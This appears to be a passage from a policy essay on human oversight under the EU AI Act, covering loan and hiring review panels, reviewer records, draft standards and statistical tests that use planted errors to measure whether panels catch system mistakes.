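Critics of group review can argue that a panel lets each member avoid responsibility for the result. People may also put in less effort when others share the task. Supporters can reply that a panel leaves a better record than a single reviewer if the bank logs each member's vote and reasons under their name. The record would show which officer noticed the mistaken debt, which one read the file and missed it, and which one gave no reason.

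This reply is convincing about what each person did. With a single reviewer, the bank has only one account of the file, whereas a dissent shows that someone could have found the mistake with the information available at the time. If the applicant can obtain the dissent, it may also help her challenge the decision, but Article 86 gives her no explicit right to see individual votes.

However, recording a dissent gives the dissenter no more power. Jana's note proves that she was right about the diploma, but the company still rejects the applicant. If the company never reads such notes, reviewers may even come to use dissent to protect themselves while the system keeps making the same mistake. Someone outside the panel should therefore have to answer each dissent that points to a general fault, and should have the power to halt the system.

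Named records can also discourage dissent. An officer who votes to overturn a refusal may have to explain the vote if the borrower later defaults, while nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The officer's safest vote is then to agree with the system. The bank can reduce this pressure by judging officers on how carefully they examine files and how well they do on test cases with known answers, and by not punishing them for single defaults.

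Companies may not want to keep records of dissents, because a file full of ignored warnings could persuade an authority that the company was negligent, which can increase a fine. But records of prompt responses to dissents would be good evidence of the organisational measures that count in a company's favour. A company that told an authority its reviewers had agreed when they had not would also risk a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for supplying misleading information. The Act does not clearly require most deployers to record dissents, so the Commission could usefully ask for this in its future guidance.

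### Anonymous and outsourced reviewers

Reviewers can be anonymous to the applicant, to one another or to the deployer, such as a bank. Hiding names from applicants protects staff from threats, and hiding them from colleagues can stop junior reviewers from following senior ones. Neither prevents the bank from knowing who cast each vote, since it could show a number beside each vote and keep the list of names separately.

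Keeping reviewers anonymous to the deployer is much harder to defend. Suppose the bank sends each file to an online platform, where three unknown people are paid a small fee to vote on it. The bank would struggle to show that it had assigned oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, as Article 26(2) requires. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* argues that even an organisational chart is not enough. The evidence it calls for is a named reviewer, the reviewer's authority to decide, the events that should trigger an intervention, the escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. The football club, too, could not log who took part in the check on its biometric system if the verifiers were unknown.

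Outsourcing to named people is easier to reconcile with the Act. Article 26(2) refers to natural persons, not employees, and Recital 73 allows the two people who verify a biometric match to come from different organisations. The European Parliament and Council also considered outside workers when they changed the Act's AI literacy rule, which covers both a deployer's staff and others who operate or use AI systems on its behalf.

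Outside reviewers may be more willing to contradict the system, since they don't depend on the bank's managers for promotion. But a contractor has a reason to hurry if it is paid per file, and to avoid overturning many decisions if it wants to keep the bank's business. Its staff may also have nobody at the bank to call when they see the same mistake repeatedly. The contract would have to give the reviewers a binding vote, enough time, and direct access to someone who can suspend the system.

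The contract should also give the bank each reviewer's name, vote and reasons, because deployers are only required to keep automatic logs that are under their control. The contract could require the contractor to compensate the bank for careless reviews, but the bank would still have to answer to the authority and explain the refusal to the applicant. For decisions as serious as loans and jobs, it is usually simpler to use named staff and add outside reviewers where they know something the staff do not, such as how German universities grade.

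## What evidence would show that group review works

Good records would let an outsider see who voted to reject an applicant and why, but not whether the panel protects applicants better than one officer would. Most of the paperwork that the Act and its guidance call for would not show this either, because it describes human oversight without measuring how well it works.

### What providers and deployers have to document

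A provider must document how its system meets Article 14. AESIA's guide, revised in December 2025, suggests 32 documents that could help companies show this. For example, the provider would write manuals on how to monitor and interrupt the system. The deployer would describe its governance model, the level of autonomy it gives the system and the procedure for that level. None of the 32 documents is a report on how well the overseers did their job.

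AESIA's guide suggests that providers build in a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs. In one example, a system that helps to award family aid proposes an amount that doesn't fit the family's income and needs. The official has to spot the mistake, mark it and enter the right range. Deployers would use this mode to train and test staff before the system goes live.

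To show that its overseers are suitable under Article 26(2), the bank would need a record of each officer's training and what each can do alone. The record should include the voting rule, because it determines how much authority each officer has.

The bank must also complete its fundamental-rights impact assessment. Only some deployers of Annex III systems have to do one, as Cyber Security 360's *DPIA, LIA e FRIA* points out. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and users of certain credit-scoring and insurance-pricing systems, so it probably does not cover Jana's employer, a private engineering company.

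The Commission published a draft template for these assessments on 16 November 2026. The template follows the structure of Article 27(1), and deployers will have to use it once it is final, according to *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The bank will also have to update the form if the details change. Under the newer wording in *Article 27 fundamental rights impact assessment for high risk AI systems*, the bank may refer to its data protection impact assessment instead of repeating the information.

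Article 27(1) requires only a description of the oversight measures, so "Three trained loan officers vote on every rejection" might be a sufficient answer, even if the officers never catch a mistake. The consultation on the template is still open, so there is time to propose a question about test results.

### The draft European standard

A harmonised standard could make the requirement more precise. Once the EU lists such a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

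According to Nannini and colleagues, the draft standard prEN 18229-1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight in January 2026. The May 2026 version, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging. Human oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3, so readers who follow AESIA's reference to Part 1 will find the wrong document.

The German version of Part 3 was published on 7 August 2026 and was open for comment until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). No final version appears to have been published by early December. Nannini and colleagues report that the European standards bodies aimed to finish by the end of 2026 and had agreed to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a favourable vote.

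DIN sells the draft but publishes its table of contents. The draft has separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and testing for it, which suggests that an on-screen warning would not be enough. Other clauses cover reaction times, overloaded overseers and the review of oversight assignments. There are also separate clauses on the powers to disregard, override and reverse an output. No heading mentions voting, and reviewer independence appears only under remote biometric identification. The headings also don't show whether the draft sets a pass mark for any test.

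The draft would help providers more than the bank, because BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* says it is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), an international draft on human oversight, offers only guidance. The bank can't count on either draft being ready before its duties begin.

### Why checklists are easy and tests are hard

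Three officers who uphold every rejection they see could still pass a quick checklist on training, automation bias and stop buttons. A longer checklist would not solve the problem. Langer and colleagues point out that one could keep adding requirements, such as particular skills or a maximum shift length, indefinitely. They also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and that an organisation could always argue afterwards that its approach had been the best possible.

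Checklists are still useful for gathering evidence. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with developers and compliance staff at a bank to turn Articles 9 to 15 into guiding questions for recruitment systems, but left empirical evaluation for later work. They also found that a provider who builds on another company's general-purpose model may lack the technical information needed to show compliance. A bank can still run a test with seeded errors in that case, because it can count the errors its officers miss without knowing how the model works.

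Langer and colleagues note that reliable conclusions about overseers' performance often require several studies, which makes testing expensive. Each setting may also need its own test. Someone overseeing an autonomous vehicle has to stay alert for hours, while someone reviewing loans may need training in moral reasoning. Such testing would be especially hard for small companies.

One option they suggest is to start with a checklist and add a test where the checklist doesn't give a clear answer. A voting panel will nearly always need the test, because no checklist can show that three people catch more errors than one person. To share the cost, the provider could run a large test with several lenders. Each lender would then only need a smaller test to confirm that its own officers do about as well.

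### Choosing and planting the errors

The Act sets no thresholds for such a test, so the procedure and all the thresholds below are proposals.

The bank first writes down which errors its officers should catch. Article 14(2) is about harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a misspelt street name would not qualify. Suitable errors might include:

- counting a debt that belongs to someone else;
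- missing part of the applicant's income;
- rejecting someone with a steady income and no arrears mainly for moving home often.

Documents can show who owes a debt and what an applicant earns, but whether frequent moves can justify a rejection is a matter of judgment. The bank should decide that before the test. If it waited for the results, it could choose whichever answer made the panel look better.

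Next, the bank copies closed files whose correct outcome it knows and plants one error each in some of the copies. These errors are best modeled on mistakes the system has made, taken from complaints and audits. The bank should also reinvestigate a random sample of ordinary rejections in depth to estimate how often the system is wrong. This may reveal kinds of error that nobody had thought of, such as the misread German grades.

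The share of errors in the test should match that estimate. Officers who find a mistake in every second file will start looking for more and will do better than in their normal work. A realistic test needs many files, though. If one rejection in ten is wrong, a test with 100 errors needs 1,000 files, and if one in fifty is wrong, it needs 5,000.

Deciding where to plant the errors is also hard. AESIA would allow forced errors only in a test environment with realistic data, because in live use they could lead to real mistakes. But officers who know they are in a test may read more carefully than usual. The bank could instead put invented applicants into the ordinary queue and have the software remove them before any letter goes out. The test would then not cause a wrong decision for any real applicant, but it would depart from AESIA's advice and require the provider's agreement.

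### Comparing the panel with one officer and with no review

The bank randomly assigns each test file to the panel or to one officer who has full power to overturn the rejection. Both arrangements should use the same amount of staff time, counting any discussion as part of the panel's time.

The bank can't simply use the panel members' individual votes to measure how well one officer would do alone, because people may check less carefully when they know that colleagues have the same file. The same officers should also take turns reviewing alone and on the panel. Otherwise the panel might look better only because its members were better.

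The comparison with no review needs no staff. Without reviewers, every planted error and every sound rejection stands, so the comparison gives the number of wrong decisions the system would make by itself.

Evaluations should report results by type of error and by affected group. Suppose a panel catches 76 of 80 errors in ordinary files but only 4 of 20 in files with foreign documents. Its overall catch rate of 80% hides that it misses most of the errors affecting applicants with foreign documents.

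The bank should also find out why each miss happened. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between having the relevant information, noticing it and interpreting it correctly. A larger panel helps mainly with noticing. If the file doesn't show whose debt it is, a fourth officer won't know either, and if all the officers misunderstand the score, the bank needs to train them better.

### How many errors are enough

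Suppose the bank wants to show that its panel misses fewer than 5% of the errors about other people's debts. It plants 59 such errors, and the panel catches them all. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of catching all 59 would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%, and a higher miss rate would make it smaller. The bank can therefore claim a miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence. The test needs at least 59 errors because with 58 the chance would be 5.1%.

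In general, a perfect result supports a miss rate below q if the number of errors, n, is large enough that:

(1 − q)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

To show with 95% confidence that group review misses fewer than 10% of errors, the bank needs to test it on 29 errors and have it catch them all. For a limit of 1%, it needs 299. For a limit of 5%, it needs 93 errors if it allows one miss and 124 if it allows two. The bank has to choose the number of errors in advance, because if it kept adding errors after each miss until the figures looked good, it would no longer have 95% confidence in the result.

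The calculation assumes that each planted error is an independent test. If all fifty-nine were copies of the same mistake, catching them would mostly show that the officers had learned to recognise that mistake. The result also applies only to errors like those the bank planted.

The standard is hard to meet. If three officers each independently catch 60% of errors, the panel misses 6.4% even when one objection is enough to overturn a rejection. A panel with a true miss rate of 1% still has about a 45% chance of failing the test by missing at least one of the 59 errors.

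The test would also take a lot of work to apply everywhere. Planting 59 errors for each of three error types in each of two groups of applicants would take 354 errors. If one file in ten contained an error, the panel would have to read 3,540 files, which would take 885 hours in total if each officer spent five minutes on each file. It would make sense to reserve this test for errors that are serious and easy to verify, such as a stranger's debt listed in an applicant's file.

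To compare the panel with one officer, the bank needs to test each on about 97 planted errors if their catch rates are 60% and 40%, or about 388 if the rates are 60% and 50%. These sample sizes give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

### Why a low override rate proves little

How often a bank's officers override the system depends on the share of outputs that are wrong (w), the catch rate (c) and the false-alarm rate (f). If the bank reports only the override rate, a low figure doesn't prove that the system is reliable.

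Override rate = wc + (1 − w)f

Suppose officers at two banks each override 5% of their system's rejections. At the first bank, 5% of the rejections are wrong, and the officers overturn all of these and no sound ones. At the second, 20% are wrong, and the officers overturn a fifth of these and 1.25% of the sound ones. Of every 1,000 rejections, 160 wrongful ones remain at the second bank, compared with none at the first.

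A high override rate is just as ambiguous, since the officers might be overturning sound rejections. The bank can interpret the rate only if it also knows how often its officers catch planted errors. A sudden change is still worth investigating. If overrides fall by half in the month after an update, the system may have improved, or the officers may have stopped reading.

### Testing whether the officers judge independently

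To check for shared mistakes, the bank has each officer record a verdict before seeing anyone else's. Suppose the three officers miss 40, 50 and 60 of the same 100 planted errors. If their misses were independent, all three would miss about 12 of the same errors (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12). If all three miss the same 30, they share a weakness that can't be seen from their individual miss rates.

Such an overlap can arise because some errors are harder to see, even if the officers don't influence one another or defer to the system. Suppose each officer misses 10% of the easy errors and 90% of the hard ones, and the test contains 50 of each. Each officer then misses half of all the errors, so the bank would expect all three to miss the same 12 or 13. They would actually all miss about 36, even if they never spoke and never saw the system's score.

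The harm to applicants is the same either way, but the remedy is different. The bank should therefore repeat the comparison within each type of error. It could also hide the score from randomly chosen officers until they have voted. If the overlap shrinks for those officers, the score probably caused part of it. If it doesn't, the bank should look at what the file contains and what the officers know.

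The bank should test separately whether discussion improves the group's verdicts. Suppose a majority of the first verdicts catches 45 of 100 planted errors, and a majority after discussion catches 58. The officers might have corrected 17 misses and dropped 4 correct objections. If discussion were as likely to do harm as good, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time, so this discussion is probably helping. The bank should also count how verdicts on sound rejections change, because officers who become more suspicious in discussion may raise more false alarms.

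### Testing whether an outsider can follow a decision

The bank can test accountability by giving a sample of closed files to someone who knows neither the officers nor the cases. This person tries to work out from the records alone who judged each file, what they saw, when they voted, what their reasons were, and what they could have done about the result. The bank then checks the answers against the software's permissions and the officers' own accounts.

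The sample should include many split votes, where the records matter most. The bank could again use 59 files. If the outsider reconstructs all 59 correctly, the bank can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of comparable files would fail.

Some of the necessary records go beyond an ordinary log. AESIA wants systems to record both what the AI proposed and what the person finally did, and Gaube and colleagues include the reasons for a decision in their template. For a panel, that means recording every vote. The officers should write their reasons when they vote, since reasons written after a complaint are easy to tailor to the outcome. Vote times are also useful, because three votes within twenty seconds on a forty-page file suggest that nobody read it.

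An officer's power to act is hard to verify from documents, because a manual may describe an override button that the officer's account can't use. An auditor should watch an officer overturn a rejection and pause the system in a test environment, and measure how long each takes. The auditor should also look for real cases in which someone used these powers and ask what happened to that person afterwards.

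### Repeating the test

A good result applies only to the system and the officers tested. AESIA calls for special attention to training and evaluation when a new version changes the system's data or model. An update might correct mistakes that officers had learned to look for and introduce others they don't expect. The bank should test again after any update that could change which applicants the system rejects, and after replacing a large share of its officers.

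Between full tests, it could plant a few errors every month. Five a month would total 60 a year, enough for the 59-error calculation if the system and the panel stay much the same. Officers also wouldn't know which weeks included planted errors, so their test performance should be closer to their usual performance.

### Two possible results for the bank's panel

Suppose the bank revises its panel before testing it. The three officers now vote separately, and one objection sends the file to a discussion, after which a majority decides. The bank gives 1,000 test files to the panel and 1,000 similar ones to single officers. Each set contains 100 planted wrongful rejections and 900 sound ones. Before the test, the bank adopts four conditions for relying on the panel:

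- the panel catches more errors than one officer, by a margin that chance is unlikely to explain;
- it does not do clearly worse than one officer on any type of error or for any group of applicants;
- its false-alarm rate is at most two percentage points higher;
- in their first verdicts, all three officers miss at most one and a half times as many errors as independence would predict.

The table shows two invented results for the panel.

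| | No review | One officer | Panel, result A | Panel, result B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else's debt (40 errors) | 0 caught | 26 | 35 | 38 |
| Missing income (30 errors) | 0 caught | 18 | 25 | 21 |
| Frequent moves (30 errors) | 0 caught | 12 | 18 | 3 |
| All wrongful rejections overturned (of 100) | 0 | 56 | 78 | 62 |
| Sound rejections overturned (of 900) | 0 | 63 | 54 | 54 |
| Wrong final decisions (of 1,000) | 100 | 107 | 76 | 92 |
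| Errors all three officers missed at first | – | – | 15 | 33 |

Result A supports the panel. The panel catches 22 more errors in every 100 than one officer, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9 to 35 for that difference. It also does better on every type of error and overturns fewer sound rejections. If each officer missed 48 errors in the first round of voting and their misses were independent, all three would have missed about 11 of the same errors. The actual figure of 15 is within the limit, and chance could easily explain the difference. If the results do not differ between groups of applicants, the bank has good evidence that the panel protects people better than one officer would for the same staff time.

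The bank would still have to tell a regulator that its panel misses 22 of every 100 wrongful rejections. The Act doesn't specify whether that is good enough, but the bank would have trouble calling its oversight effective if it could cheaply reduce that number.

Result B defeats the claim, although a summary could make it look like a success. The panel makes fewer wrong decisions than either one officer or the system alone, and it catches 62 errors against one officer's 56. But that difference of 6 could easily be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from about −8 to 20. The panel also catches only 3 of the 30 errors about frequent moves, while single officers catch 12. All three officers initially missed the same 33 errors, three times as many as we would expect if they made their mistakes independently.

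The first verdicts show part of the cause. In result B, at least one officer objected to 8 of the 30 rejections for frequent moves, but the panel dropped 5 of these objections in discussion. No officer objected to the other 22, so a better discussion would not have helped those applicants. The bank should ask the provider why the system gives so much weight to changes of address, and have single officers review these rejections in the meantime. It could also change the panel's rule so that an objection about frequent moves stands unless the other officers point to something else in the file that justifies the rejection. It would then need to test the rule on different errors, because the officers will remember the old ones.
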